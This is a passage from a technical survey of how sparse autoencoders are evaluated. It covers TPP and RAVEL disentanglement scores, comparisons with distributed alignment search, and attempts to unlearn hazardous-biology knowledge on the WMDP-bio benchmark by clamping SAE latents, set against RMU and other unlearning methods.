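Ablating more latents removes a concept more completely but increases the risk of affecting other concepts. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, measured TPP on a Gemma Scope SAE with about 65,000 latents, trained on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. The average score was 0.09 with 50 latents ablated per class and 0.35 with 500. Scores at the 50-latent setting vary a lot between runs. For this SAE, much of the information the probes use seems to be spread over hundreds of latents, many more than a person would want to inspect.

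### TPP scores by architecture

The 2024 experiments used layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B and ablated up to 50 latents per class. TopK and JumpReLU SAEs scored clearly higher than ReLU SAEs, as they did on SCR. The TopK SAEs reached 80% of their final score after 10% of their training, while the ReLU SAEs reached that level only at the next checkpoint, after 31%. As with SCR, Karvonen and colleagues also tried having Claude 3.5 Sonnet filter the latents by how well they match the concept. Scores with and without the filter correlated at 0.88.

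A ReLU SAE with random weights, before any training, did relatively well on the unfiltered version, which is a reason for caution about those scores. Karvonen and colleagues attribute this to the SAE's density, with about 9,000 latents active at once to represent a vector of only 2,304 numbers. With so many random directions, some will point partly along the probe's weights by chance, and ablating the best 50 could remove a good part of what the probe uses, even though those latents wouldn't stand for anything a person could name. The scores with and without the filter began to agree once training had made the SAE sparser.

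Density seems to help trained SAEs as well. In SAEBench, SAEs with an L0 above 400 scored higher on TPP, though the usual range is 20 to 200. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that an SAE with few active latents has to combine several concepts in each one, making it harder to remove one concept alone. That may be right, but choosing SAEs by TPP would leave researchers with hundreds of active latents per token, and much of the appeal of SAEs was having only a few to examine.

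### Moving Paris to Japan

*RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced a test that scores the language model's answers instead of linear probes. RAVEL (Resolving Attribute-Value Entanglements in Language Models) contains five types of entity: cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations. Each entity has at least four attributes. A city, for example, has a country, language, continent, time zone, latitude and longitude. The goal is to change one attribute of an entity in the model's activations and leave the others unchanged.

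The method is an interchange intervention, which copies part of the model's internal state from one text to another. Suppose the target attribute is a city's country. The researcher runs the model on a sentence about Tokyo and records the activations of the latents thought to encode that attribute. The researcher then runs the model on "Paris is in the country of" and replaces the activations of those latents on "Paris" with the ones recorded for Tokyo. If the latents encode the country, the model should answer "Japan". When the researcher makes the same replacement in a prompt about the language people in Paris speak, the model should still answer "French".

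Because the replacement activations come from a real text, each latent takes a value it could have on real text, which isn't true when a latent is clamped to a negative value. The combination of values can still be new to the model, since no ordinary text puts a French-speaking Paris in Japan.

**The two scores.** The cause score is the share of interventions that change the target attribute to the new entity's value. The isolation score is the share of prompts about other attributes on which the model keeps its original answer, averaged over those attributes. The final score is the mean of the two:

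Disentangle = (Cause + Isolation) / 2

An intervention that changed nothing would get a final score of about 0.5, so a score of 0.6 is a modest result. The test mostly uses facts that the model gets right, so such an intervention would have an isolation score of about 1 and a cause score of about 0.

**Choosing the latents.** Huang and colleagues picked latents with a linear classifier trained to predict the attribute. SAEBench instead learns a mask over all the latents, which selects them by what happens when their values are swapped. Each latent j gets a trainable number m_j, and during training its new activation is a blend of the values for the two cities:

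h_j = (1 − s_j) h_j(Paris) + s_j h_j(Tokyo),  with s_j = σ(m_j / T)

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the m_j to raise the cause and isolation scores together, and gradually lowers the temperature T from 1 to 0.0001. Lowering T pushes each s_j towards 0 or 1, so by the end every latent takes either its Paris value or its Tokyo value.

Karvonen and colleagues train the mask on 7,000 examples, half for each score, and test it on 3,000 others. They use two types of entity, cities (country, continent and language) and Nobel laureates (country of birth, field and gender), and swap the latents only at the last token of the name. Unlike in SCR and TPP, they don't add the SAE's reconstruction error back, because doing so often lowered the final score by about 0.02. This is probably because the error contains information about the entity that the SAE didn't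 capture, such as some of the evidence that Paris is in France.

RAVEL is more forgiving than TPP in one respect, because its mask is trained on thousands of examples of the desired outcome and isn't restricted to 20 latents. A good score shows that the SAE has separated the attributes well enough for a trained mask to find the right latents, though a person reading the latents' labels might not find them.

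### How far SAEs are from supervised directions

The strongest competing method in these experiments is distributed alignment search (DAS). Like the mask, DAS is trained on interchange interventions, but instead of choosing among existing latents, it learns a rotation of the activation vector into new coordinates, so that swapping the first k coordinates changes the model's answer as intended. Standard DAS is trained only for the cause score. Huang and colleagues added the isolation score to the training objective and called the result multi-task DAS (MDAS).

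They compared the methods on Llama2-7B, an open model from Meta, once with entities and once with prompts that the methods hadn't seen in training. In the table, a neuron is one number in the activation vector.

| Method | New entities (%) | New prompts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Swapping the whole activation vector | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| SAE latents | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| Mask over neurons, trained for both scores | 53.7 | 53.9 |
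| DAS | 56.5 | 57.3 |
| MDAS | 60.1 | 65.6 |

The SAE did no better than leaving the model unchanged. But it was an early and fairly small SAE, with 16,384 latents, and choosing latents by how well they predict an attribute may miss the ones the model relies on.

Newer SAEs with a learned mask do better. The Gemma Scope SAE that Chanin tested had an average final score of 0.706 and a cause score of 0.676, which implies an isolation score of about 0.74. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) reports 0.73 to 0.74 for several Matryoshka SAEs, the type that did best on RAVEL in SAEBench. As an upper reference point, Karvonen and colleagues trained MDAS, a supervised method, jointly with a mask and reached 0.87. They trained it for ten passes over the data instead of two because it has more parameters to fit. If doing nothing scores 0.5, an SAE at 0.706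 covers about 56% of the distance from 0.5 to 0.87, and one at 0.74 covers about 65%.

It is unclear how much of the improvement since Huang and colleagues' experiment came from better SAEs, because the model, the attributes and the way of choosing latents also changed.

A perfect score may also be out of reach for any method. Huang and colleagues found that country and language were among the hardest pairs of attributes to separate, as were latitude and longitude. When they changed a city's country, its language tended to change too, even with MDAS, though they could separate language from continent. The Paris example is therefore one of the hardest cases in the dataset, and a failure on it may reflect how the model stores the two facts more than any fault in the SAE. The layer also matters, since the MDAS isolation score for country rose from 0.5 at layer 8 of Llama2-7B to 0.8 at layer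 16.

### Do latents beat neurons?

DAS is a demanding standard for an SAE because it learns directions specifically for the attribute being tested, while an SAE learns one set of latents for all attributes. A mask over neurons is a fairer comparison because it has the same supervision as a mask over latents. If latents are better units than neurons, the mask over latents should perform better.

Chaudhary and Geiger (2024) made this comparison early on in *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small*, using the RAVEL data on countries and continents. They tested four public SAEs for GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model. One was a TopK SAE from OpenAI, and one was a ReLU SAE by Joseph Bloom. The other two, from Apollo Research, were also trained to preserve the model's output. GPT-2 small does poorly on geography, so even with five worked examples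 in each prompt, only 40 cities with one-token names were left. Pairing them gave 1,600 interventions on the country and 1,600 on the continent. The table gives the final score for each target.

| Units swapped | Layer 1: country / continent (%) | Layer 5: country / continent (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 71 / 72 | 73 / 72 |
| OpenAI TopK SAE | 73 / 73 | 70 / 70 |
| Bloom ReLU SAE | 43 / 45 | 64 / 62 |
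| Apollo SAEs (range of the two) | 54–59 / 52–57 | 44 / 39–40 |
| DAS | 94 / 96 | 94 / 96 |

Only the OpenAI SAE scored as well as the neurons, and no SAE came close to DAS. The high DAS scores show that GPT-2 small has directions that separate a city's country from its continent, even though the country determines the continent. The SAEs' lower scores therefore can't be explained by a lack of such directions in the model, and an SAE whose latents lined up with them could have scored as high as DAS.

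The component accuracies show that the OpenAI SAE could change a city's country but often changed its continent too. When Chaudhary and Geiger targeted the country at layer 1, the country changed as intended 95% of the time, but the continent stayed the same only 51% of the time. The figures for neurons were similar, at 96% and 46%.

The other SAEs did badly partly because their reconstructions were poor. Chaudhary and Geiger also tested replacing the activation vector with the SAE's reconstruction without swapping anything. At layer 1, the model still answered about 95% of the questions correctly with the OpenAI SAE, but only 56% of those about countries and 47% of those about continents with the Bloom SAE. With one of the Apollo SAEs it answered almost none correctly. An intervention can't preserve a fact that the reconstruction has lost, so these low scores don't necessarily mean that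 the latents fail to separate countries from continents. Poor reconstruction less easily explains the OpenAI SAE's result, because its reconstruction was good.

The experiment was small, and its training and test sets drew on the same 40 cities, but a later benchmark produced a similar result. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) compared interpretability methods on four kinds of task, including arithmetic and school science questions, with models of up to 8 billion parameters. One section of the benchmark tests whether a method can find the part of an activation vector that holds a particular variable, again by swapping values between inputs. Supervised DAS did best on this test, and SAE latents were no better than neurons.

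Atticus Geiger helped develop DAS and co-wrote RAVEL, the GPT-2 study and MIB, so these results aren't independent. But SAEBench, which comes from a largely separate group that builds and studies SAEs, shows a gap in the same direction between 0.87 and the SAE scores.

Other methods may do better than DAS. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), which covers a later open competition based on MIB, reports substantial improvements from methods that use nonlinear functions to find the variables. These methods can separate facts that no rotation of the activation vector can separate. An SAE's decoder can only add up fixed directions, so choosing better latents might not be enough for SAEs to match the nonlinear methods.

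## Unlearning hazardous knowledge by clamping latents

RAVEL tests whether an edit can change one fact about a city. Unlearning requires an edit to remove a model's knowledge of a whole subject and leave its other knowledge intact. In SAEBench's unlearning metric, the subject is biology that could help someone make a weapon.

### The questions

The test questions come from the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a multiple-choice set that Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) released in *The WMDP Benchmark* to measure hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Most earlier tests of this kind were private, so outside researchers couldn't use them to develop safeguards. The biology part, WMDP-bio, has 1,273 four-option questions. They cover the history of biological weapons and bioterrorism, genetics, viral vectors (viruses modified to carry genes into cells) and research on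 viruses that could cause pandemics.

A public test of actual weapons knowledge would be dangerous, so Li and colleagues wrote questions about knowledge that is a precursor to, closely related to or a component of hazardous knowledge. At least two experts from different organisations checked each question, and the team removed sensitive and export-controlled material. A model that scores poorly probably also lacks the more dangerous knowledge. A high score is harder to interpret, because a model may recall many separate facts without being able to combine them into a working plan.

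The questions also serve as a benchmark for unlearning. AI companies mostly rely on training their models to refuse harmful requests, but users can get around refusals with cleverly worded prompts. A model that no longer has the knowledge can't reveal it, whatever the prompt. Li and colleagues want unlearning to preserve ordinary biology knowledge, along with knowledge mainly useful for defence, such as biosafety protocols.

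### Choosing the latents and clamping them

In *Applying Sparse Autoencoders to Unlearn Knowledge in Language Models*, Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024) clamped SAE latents to try to unlearn the knowledge tested by WMDP-bio. They used two small chat models from Google, gemma-2b-it and the newer gemma-2-2b-it. For gemma-2b-it they trained their own SAE, with about 16,000 latents, on layer 9 of 18. For gemma-2-2b-it they used SAEs from Gemma Scope.

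Their main procedure needs a forget set, here texts related to biological weapons, and a retain set, here Wikipedia articles. It has four steps:

1. For each latent, measure the share of tokens on which it activates in each set.
2. Discard every latent whose share on the retain set is above a threshold, for example 1%.
3. Rank the remaining latents by their share on the forget set and select the top N.
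4. While the model is answering questions, clamp each selected latent to a fixed negative value, −c, wherever it activates.

Farrell and colleagues use "sparsity" to mean the share of tokens on which a latent activates, as *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning* (2025) explains. The term is misleading because a latent with high "sparsity" activates often.

Suppose a latent for viruses activates on 3% of the forget tokens and 0.2% of the retain tokens, a latent for commas activates on 5% of both, and a latent for hospitals activates on 0.4% and 0.3%. With a threshold of 1% on the retain tokens, the procedure discards the comma latent and ranks the virus latent above the hospital latent. The procedure uses only these frequencies, not labels or the model's answers, so it takes little compute but can select the wrong latents. If the forget texts were scientific papers and the retain texts were from Wikipedia,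 a latent for citations might activate on many forget tokens and few retain tokens. The procedure would then rank it highly even though it is unrelated to biology.

Farrell and colleagues also tried choosing latents by their effect on the answers. For each question, they used gradients to estimate how much each latent contributed to the model's preference for the correct option over the others. They clamped the 20 latents with the highest estimates to −20 to check which of them changed the answer. Then they dropped latents that caused too many errors on unrelated questions, as well as the 3–5% that badly damaged the model's predictions on ordinary text. On gemma-2b-it, this method produced slightly fewer side effects than the one based on activation shares. However, because it uses test questions to select latents, it can select ones that matter only for those questions or for the multiple-choice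 format.

Clamping a latent's activation produced about as much unlearning as multiplying it by a negative constant, but had fewer side effects, especially when editing several latents at once.

### Which questions count

Before any intervention, gemma-2b-it answered 560 of the 1,273 questions correctly (44.0%). Guessing would give about 25%, so many of those correct answers could be luck, and losing a lucky answer is not evidence of unlearning. Farrell and colleagues therefore gave the model every question with its four options in all 24 possible orders, and kept only the 172 questions (13.5% of the set) it answered correctly every time.

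The filter is good at excluding lucky guesses. It also corrects for a bias toward one letter, because a model that always answers "A" is right in only six of the 24 orders. But it may be too strict. If the model always answered some questions correctly and guessed the rest with a one-in-four chance of being right, a score of 560 would mean that it reliably answered about 322 questions, nearly twice as many as the filter kept.

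The wording of the options can also give away the answer, whatever order they are in. In WMDP-bio the longest option is correct in 42% of the questions. Options such as "All of the above" are usually correct too, and gemma-2b-it tends to choose them even when they come first. Farrell and colleagues tested for such shortcuts by showing the model the options without the question. It still chose correctly in all 24 orders for 39 of the 172 questions, and in at least 20 orders for 72. Some of the correct options may be recognisable as true statements on their own, which would take some knowledge of biology. But for a good part of the test, a correct answer before clamping is weak evidence that the model knew the fact, so a wrong answer afterwards is weak evidence that it has forgotten it.

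To measure side effects, they used questions from MMLU (Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a large set of multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects. They chose high school US history, geography, college computer science and human aging, and applied the same filter, which left 97 questions for gemma-2b-it and 300 for gemma-2-2b-it. They also measured the loss added, which is how much worse the model became at predicting the next token on 50,000 tokens of ordinary web text. None of the four MMLU subjects is biology, so a model that had forgotten all of biology, including the parts that Li and colleagues want to keep, could still answer every MMLU question correctly.

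### Latent #9163

Farrell and colleagues describe in detail latent #9163 in the SAE for gemma-2b-it, an easily labelled latent that activates on text about evolution, natural selection, mutation and adaptation. Its highest activation was 10.88 across about 176,000 tokens from WMDP-bio and 2.6 across the same number of tokens of web text, where it responded to similar topics.

They tested it on a question about antibiotic resistance in animals. The correct option, A, mentions selective pressure, and the latent activates mainly on that option. They clamped the latent to values from 0 down to −200 and recorded the probability that the model gave to each answer:

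| Value of latent #9163 | Effect on the answer |
|---|---|
| 0 (zero-ablation) | no noticeable change; probability of A above 0.99 |
| down to −5 | very little change |
| −10 to −15 | A begins to lose probability to C |
| about −18 to −20 | probability of C above 0.99 |
| beyond −20 | answer stays about the same, while the loss added grows by several orders of magnitude |

Even the largest clamp values added little loss in absolute terms, and accuracy on the MMLU questions didn't fall until the clamp went beyond −30. So within some range, clamping one latent flipped the answer with almost no measured side effects.

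In the top row of the table, deleting the latent's contribution did not change the answer. This is evidence against the idea that an interpretable latent holds the knowledge its label describes. Other latents, or the part of the activation vector that the SAE fails to reconstruct, may carry the same information. Another possibility is that the latent represents the topic of the text but not the fact needed to answer the question. A model that has identified the topic as natural selection must still use what it has learned about bacteria to choose between four statements. Removing the topic signal at layer 9 also leaves the words of the prompt available to the model through other directions in the vector.

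Ablation may have weakened the answer without visibly changing its probability, because the probability was already so close to 1. If the score behind option A (its logit) is 8 points above each of the others, A has a probability of 0.999. If the lead shrinks to 6, the probability is still 0.993. But Farrell and colleagues also looked at the logits and found that the logit for A began to fall only at clamped values of −10 to −15, so ablation can't have weakened the answer much.

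The size of the edits suggests that clamping is closer to steering the model away from a topic than to removing something it knows. Clamping an active latent to −15 subtracts more than 15 times its direction from the vector, but the latent never added more than 10.88 times its direction in the text examined. The answer changed only once the edit was larger than anything the latent normally adds. In a benchmark that used zero-ablation, as SCR and TPP do, this latent would have had no effect on this question.

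Farrell and colleagues conclude more generally that negative values are necessary and that zero-ablation is ineffective. The detailed evidence they cite involves only one latent, #9163, and one question. Zero-ablating all the latents that carry a topic might still work, although splitting and absorption would make it hard to find them all.

They then varied the order of the options in the same question. With the latent clamped, the model answered incorrectly in 19 of the 24 orders and correctly in five. A model without the knowledge should be right in no more than six, so the question counts as unlearned. For other latents and questions, the number of orders answered incorrectly ranged from 2 to 24.

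The altered model gave option C a probability above 0.99, whereas a model that had simply lost the fact might be expected to spread its probability across the options. Farrell and colleagues distinguish between destroying knowledge, after which the model should guess, and replacing it, after which the model should be consistently wrong. They leave open which is easier to achieve or more desirable. The difference may matter for safety because someone who knows that the model has been altered can learn something from a consistent error.

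### Removing knowledge or disrupting the model

To test whether any strong intervention would produce a wrong answer, Farrell and colleagues first clamped randomly chosen latents that were active on the same prompt. Some had no effect on the answer, and others changed it but with large side effects. Only clamping biology-related latents produced substantial unlearning with small side effects.

This supports the choice of biology latents, but it doesn't show why they work. Choosing a different latent changes both which tokens are edited, which depends on the encoder, and the direction of the edit, which depends on the decoder. A biology latent might have few side effects just because it is inactive on history questions, and its direction could be irrelevant. If so, the encoder would be detecting biology text, and the large negative clamp would be pushing the model's activations into a state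 that doesn't occur in ordinary use.

Farrell and colleagues designed a second control that separates the encoder's role from the decoder's. They kept the encoders of the selected biology latents as triggers and paired each one with a random latent, which they clamped to a large negative value whenever the biology latent activated. The edits therefore happened on the same tokens as before but pushed the vector in unrelated directions.

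On gemma-2-2b-it, with ten latents at layer 3, using random directions instead of the biology latents' real ones made unlearning much weaker and increased the added loss. The latents' directions clearly matter in this case. On gemma-2b-it, with latents from layer 9, unlearning worked as well with random directions as with the real ones.

The result for gemma-2b-it makes the effect of latent #9163 harder to interpret, since that latent comes from the same model and SAE. In that setting, recognising biology and then disrupting the model is enough to produce the drop in accuracy, so the drop is no evidence that the latents' directions represent biological knowledge. A simple classifier for biology text, combined with noise, might have worked as well.

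The result for gemma-2-2b-it is more favorable to SAEs but also doesn't show that the knowledge was removed. A direction can be specific to biology and still work by giving later layers the wrong input, for instance one that represents a question about viruses as a question about something else. It is also unclear why the results differ between the models, since the two experiments used different layers, SAEs and methods of choosing latents.

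Clamping changes only the activations and leaves the weights as they were, so in one sense it can't remove knowledge from either model. Anyone who has the weights can run the model without the clamp. Farrell and colleagues see a use for the method where a company keeps the weights and customers can use the model only through its servers.

Each latent covers only a narrow topic, so unlearning a larger share of WMDP-bio takes several latents. Clamping 10 to 20 latents at layer 3 of gemma-2-2b-it made the model fail a significant proportion of the questions. Ten latents seemed to work best, adding less loss than 20 or 50. Farrell and colleagues compared these results with RMU, a fine-tuning method for unlearning, and concluded that SAEs or the ways of intervening on them would need to improve a good deal.

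### How SAEBench scores unlearning

Karvonen and colleagues turned the procedure into a score for comparing SAEs, using gemma-2-2b-it. For each SAE they try every combination of these values:

| Choice | Values |
|---|---|
| Highest share of retain tokens on which a latent may activate | 0.1%, 1% |
| Number of latents | 10, 20 |
| Clamped value | −25, −50, −100, −200 |

That makes 2 × 2 × 4 = 16 settings. For each, they measure accuracy on WMDP-bio and on the same four MMLU subjects, counting only questions that the unmodified model answers correctly in every order, so both accuracies start at 1. They then choose the setting with the lowest WMDP-bio accuracy among those that keep MMLU accuracy above 0.99. Stronger unlearning gets a higher score, so the published number appears to be 1 minus that WMDP-bio accuracy.

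Here is an invented SAE with three settings instead of 16, tested on 300 MMLU questions:

| Setting | MMLU accuracy | WMDP-bio accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 10 latents at −25 | 299/300 = 0.997 | 0.94 |
| 10 latents at −100 | 298/300 = 0.993 | 0.81 |
| 20 latents at −200 | 291/300 = 0.970 | 0.35 |

The strongest intervention unlearns the most but causes nine errors on MMLU, so it doesn't count. Of the other two, clamping 10 latents at −100 gives the lower WMDP-bio accuracy, so the score is 1 − 0.81 = 0.19.

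If that setting had caused one more MMLU error, its accuracy would have been exactly 0.99, and the limit requires more than 0.99. The score would then have come from the mildest setting and dropped to 0.06. The limit makes sense because a model that unlearns virology should still know geography, but it can let a single question cause a large difference between SAEs' scores.

Karvonen and colleagues choose the best of 16 results by accuracy on the same questions that provide the score, so chance variation between settings will tend to make the score somewhat too high. This bias applies to every SAE, so it may affect comparisons between SAEs less than absolute scores. The score also leaves out the increase in loss on ordinary text, which Farrell and colleagues treated as a second measure of side effects.

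None of the 16 settings zero-ablates the latents, so a good unlearning score means that a strong push along 10 or 20 of an SAE's latents lowers WMDP-bio accuracy without damaging accuracy on the four other subjects. It doesn't mean that those latents contain the knowledge, and the score doesn't include the random-direction control.

An SAE can have a very low unlearning score even if it does well on other measures. Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring SAEs, lists an auto-interp score of 0.83 and an unlearning score of 0.08 for a Gemma Scope SAE with 16,384 latents on layer 12 (*gemma-2-2b · 12-gemmascope-res-16k*). If the unlearning score is 1 minus the accuracy, then at the best permitted setting the model still correctly answered 92% of the WMDP-bio questions it had answered correctly before.

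### Late layers and a single test set

An SAE's layer has a large effect on its unlearning score. Karvonen and colleagues tested Gemma Scope SAEs with between 16,000 and a million latents on three layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. Unlearning worked best at earlier layers. At the last layer tested (layer 19 in the 2B model and layer 31 in the 9B model), scores were near zero at every width.

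Since width made no difference, poor SAEs are an unlikely explanation. The edit may instead come too late. The clamp acts on tokens where biology latents activate, mostly in the question and the options, while the model gives its answer at the end of the prompt. By layer 19 of 26, the model may already have moved the information it needs to the last token, in which case changing earlier tokens would have little effect on the answer. Karvonen and colleagues describe this happening in the first-letter task, where ablating latents on a word has no effect in later layers because the information has already moved to the final token. They don't test whether it also happens with WMDP-bio.

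If this explanation is right, a score near zero at a late layer is weak evidence of whether the SAE there has good biology latents. Differences in unlearning score between SAEs from different layers would mostly reflect the layers rather than the quality of the SAEs. Karvonen and colleagues advise researchers to test new kinds of SAE at several layers and levels of sparsity, and this advice matters more for unlearning than for most metrics.

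SAEBench also tests unlearning on only one subject, biology. An unlearning test needs a model that already knows the material, and WMDP-bio was the only existing test set on which Gemma-2-2B did well enough. Farrell and colleagues had chosen biology for a similar reason, because their models did worse on the chemistry and cybersecurity questions. Each SAEBench unlearning score depends on at most 20 latents per setting, out of thousands or even a million. An SAE could represent biology unusually well or badly by chance, and the score would not reveal it. Karvonen and colleagues suggest using larger models, which could pass more of the existing tests, or writing new tests that suit small ones.

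The unlearning test needs the chat version of Gemma-2-2B, which answers the WMDP-bio questions better than the base version, but the Gemma Scope SAEs for this model were trained on the base version. Farrell and colleagues checked whether the SAEs carry over by replacing the activations at one layer with the SAE's reconstruction. This added 0.86 to the base model's loss and 0.89 to the chat model's, so the SAE fits the two about equally well. In the only systematic audit of SAEBench's reliability, Chanin measured how much most of the other scores vary when the same SAE is tested repeatedly. He left out unlearning because he used base models, so there is no comparable estimate of how large a difference between two unlearning scores must be to be meaningful.

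## SAE-based unlearning compared with dedicated unlearning methods

An unlearning method should lower a model's score on WMDP-bio, a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology, without damaging the rest of the model's knowledge. Lowering the score alone is easy, because any change that ruins the model will do it. Before anyone tried clamping SAE latents, researchers had developed several unlearning methods that use no SAE, most of which fine-tune the model's weights.

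### How the dedicated methods work

The usual point of comparison is RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning), which Li and colleagues released together with the WMDP questions. It fine-tunes a few of the model's layers to make this loss small:

L = ‖h_f − c u‖² + α ‖h_r − h_r⁰‖²

Here h_f is the activation vector on a forget-set token at one chosen layer, and u is a random direction that stays fixed during training. The first term, the forget loss, is small when h_f is close to c times u. Later layers then receive nearly the same meaningless input for a question about anthrax as for one about viral vectors. The second term, the retain loss, is small when the vector on a retain-set token, h_r, stays close to h_r⁰, the vector the original model produces there. Applying RMU requires choosing the layer, the scaling factor c and the retain-loss weight α.

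RMU may be more like clamping than its formula implies. Farrell and colleagues cite an analysis suggesting that an RMU model works partly by detecting harmful prompts and then adding a large vector that drowns out its other activations. Clamping does something similar with SAE features, which a researcher can inspect.

Gradient ascent is an older and cruder method that raises the model's loss on the forget set, making those texts less likely. The loss has no upper limit, so training can continue until the model is useless. Negative preference optimization (NPO) treats the forget texts as answers the model should avoid. Its updates shrink as a text's probability falls below its value under the original model, which reduces the risk of collapse.

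*SAEs Can Improve Unlearning* reports results for gradient ascent and NPO on BBC news articles from MUSE, a benchmark for unlearning news and books. Gradient ascent cut the score for knowledge of the forgotten articles from 29.5 to 0, but also cut the score for the retained articles from 26.8 to 0.1. NPO left knowledge of the retained articles intact, but lowered the score for the forgotten articles only to 25.1.

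### Static clamping against RMU

Farrell and colleagues compared their clamping method with RMU on gemma-2-2b-it. They clamped 10, 20 or 50 latents at layer 3 and tried three values each for RMU's steering coefficient, retain weight and layer. Both methods reached similar accuracy on WMDP-bio. Clamping caused more errors on unrelated MMLU questions but increased loss less on ordinary web text.

Clamping probably causes the lower loss on web text because it changes nothing on tokens where the chosen latents are inactive, and biology is rare in web text, whereas RMU changes weights that process every token. The MMLU errors may come from questions that overlap with biology. When *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning* later replicated the clamping method, accuracy stayed at 100% on history, geography and computer science and fell to 96.5% on human aging, the subject closest to biology. That drop is only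 about three wrong answers, so it is weak evidence.

### Conditional clamping

In *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning*, Khoriaty, Shportko and colleagues (2025) tried to reduce the side effects by clamping less often. They used the base version of Gemma-2-2B and a Gemma Scope SAE with about 16,000 latents at layer 7. They chose latents by comparing hazardous biology texts with harmless ones, which should avoid latents that respond to biology in general.

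Their first variant, Clamp Prime, clamps a latent only when its activation exceeds a small threshold, rather than whenever it is above zero. They say this is because latents are rarely exactly zero. That is hard to reconcile with a JumpReLU SAE, in which nearly all latents are exactly zero on any given token.

The second variant, Refusal Clamp, uses the biology latents only as a trigger. If any of them exceeds the threshold, the procedure clamps one other latent, labeled as refusal-related. The best version used ten trigger latents and clamped the refusal latent to −500.

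| | WMDP-bio accuracy (%) | MMLU accuracy, four subjects (%) | Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 58.6 | 57.1 | 0 |
| RMU | 31.5 | 58.3 | 0.807 |
| Clamp Prime | 29.9 | 55.2 | 0.796 |
| Refusal Clamp | 27.2 | 53.5 | 0.823 |

The last column is a score that Khoriaty and colleagues devised. They first compute retention, the share of above-chance accuracy that survives the intervention:

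R = (accuracy after − 0.25) / (accuracy before − 0.25), capped at 1

Alignment is R on MMLU multiplied by 1 − R on WMDP-bio. Refusal Clamp has an R of 0.88 on MMLU and 0.065 on WMDP-bio, so its Alignment is 0.88 × 0.935, or about 0.82.

Refusal Clamp beats RMU by only 0.016 on this score. One more percentage point of MMLU accuracy would raise its score by about 0.03, so a few questions could change the score by more than the lead. Khoriaty and colleagues describe their method as having fewer side effects than RMU, but in their results the method's MMLU accuracy is almost five points lower than RMU's. They acknowledge that they used different retain texts for the two methods, with Wikipedia articles for training RMU and harmless biology texts for choosing the latents to clamp. This probably gave clamping a slight advantage on subjects close to biology.

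Clamping the refusal latent to −500 pushes the model away from whatever the latent represents. If the label is right, this should make refusals less likely, so refusal can't explain why accuracy fell. More plausibly, the biology latents detect the topic and the large push then disrupts the model, as seemed to happen with random directions on gemma-2b-it. In a small adversarial test, both the Refusal Clamp model and the RMU model wrote gibberish.

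### Classifying the whole text first

In *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning*, Muhamed, Bonato and colleagues argue that the weakness of earlier clamping was that it decided whether to intervene token by token, so a single word such as "virus" in a history question could trigger a clamp. Their method, Dynamic SAE Guardrails (DSG), first checks whether the whole text is about the forbidden topic and doesn't intervene if it isn't.

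DSG computes the ratio of each latent's mean squared activation on the forget set to that on the retain set. It keeps the latents in the top 5% or 10% by this ratio, then selects those with the highest mean squared activation on the forget set, usually 10 to 20.

The argument for squaring is short. Suppose that zero-ablating latent j shifts the model's output by h_j g_j, where the vector g_j describes how the latent acts on the output, and suppose the output has Gaussian noise of variance σ². The divergence between the outputs with and without the latent is then

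‖g_j‖² h_j² / (2σ²)

so the average effect of ablation is proportional to the average of h_j². The factor ‖g_j‖² cancels in the ratio, because both averages belong to the same latent. It doesn't cancel in the final ranking, which compares different latents. A very active latent that hardly affects the output can therefore rank high.

DSG classifies a text by calculating the share of tokens on which at least one selected latent is active. It compares this share with a threshold, usually the 95th percentile of the shares on the retain set. Suppose the threshold is 10%. If the selected latents are active on 24 of 80 tokens (30%) in a question about viral vectors, DSG intervenes. If they are active on 4 of 80 tokens (5%) in a question about the Black Death, the model answers normally. Farrell and colleagues' method would have clamped latents on those four tokens.

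Once the gate opens, DSG sets every selected latent to −c on every token, even where the latent was inactive. This is closer to steering than to the clamping described so far, because with c at several hundred, the latents' original activations have little effect and every token gets nearly the same large shift.

Muhamed and colleagues tested DSG on gemma-2-2b-it with the 522 WMDP-bio questions that the model answers correctly in every order of the options. For each method, they chose the setting that lowered WMDP-bio accuracy the most while keeping at least 99% of the accuracy on the MMLU questions. The model scored 29.6% on WMDP-bio with DSG, close to the 25% expected from guessing, compared with 50.0% with RMU and 59.2% with static clamping. It still scored above 97% with gradient ascent and NPO, presumably because any setting that lowered the score further reduced MMLU accuracy too much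 to qualify.

Muhamed and colleagues also graded the model's conversation with MT-Bench, in which a language model scores answers out of ten. The DSG model got 7.78 and the unmodified model 7.36. The difference is probably noise, because there is no obvious reason why removing biology would improve conversation, and the reported variance of 0.16 between runs makes the difference about one standard deviation.

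The news and book tests in MUSE are more demanding because the text to be unlearned closely resembles the text to be retained. The book test requires removing knowledge of the Harry Potter novels while preserving knowledge from a Harry Potter fan wiki. DSG lowered the score for knowledge of the novels from 33.9 to 1.8, while the wiki score rose slightly, from 35.3 to 37.1. RMU lowered the novels score only to 32.6. DSG was less effective at preventing word-for-word recitation, reducing that score by less than half.

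In another experiment, Muhamed and colleagues used no forget or retain texts. They searched Neuronpedia's labels for "Biology", took the top 20 latents and tried several thresholds for the gate. The best threshold, 60%, outperformed both RMU and static clamping. Labels alone can therefore be enough to find latents that recognise the topic. But the researchers needed test results to choose the threshold. A gate built on latents that respond to all of biology would presumably also block harmless biology questions, and the four MMLU subjects don't test for this.

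### Latents as a guide for changing the weights

Anyone with a model's weights can run it without the clamp, so several groups have used SAE latents only to decide how to change the weights.

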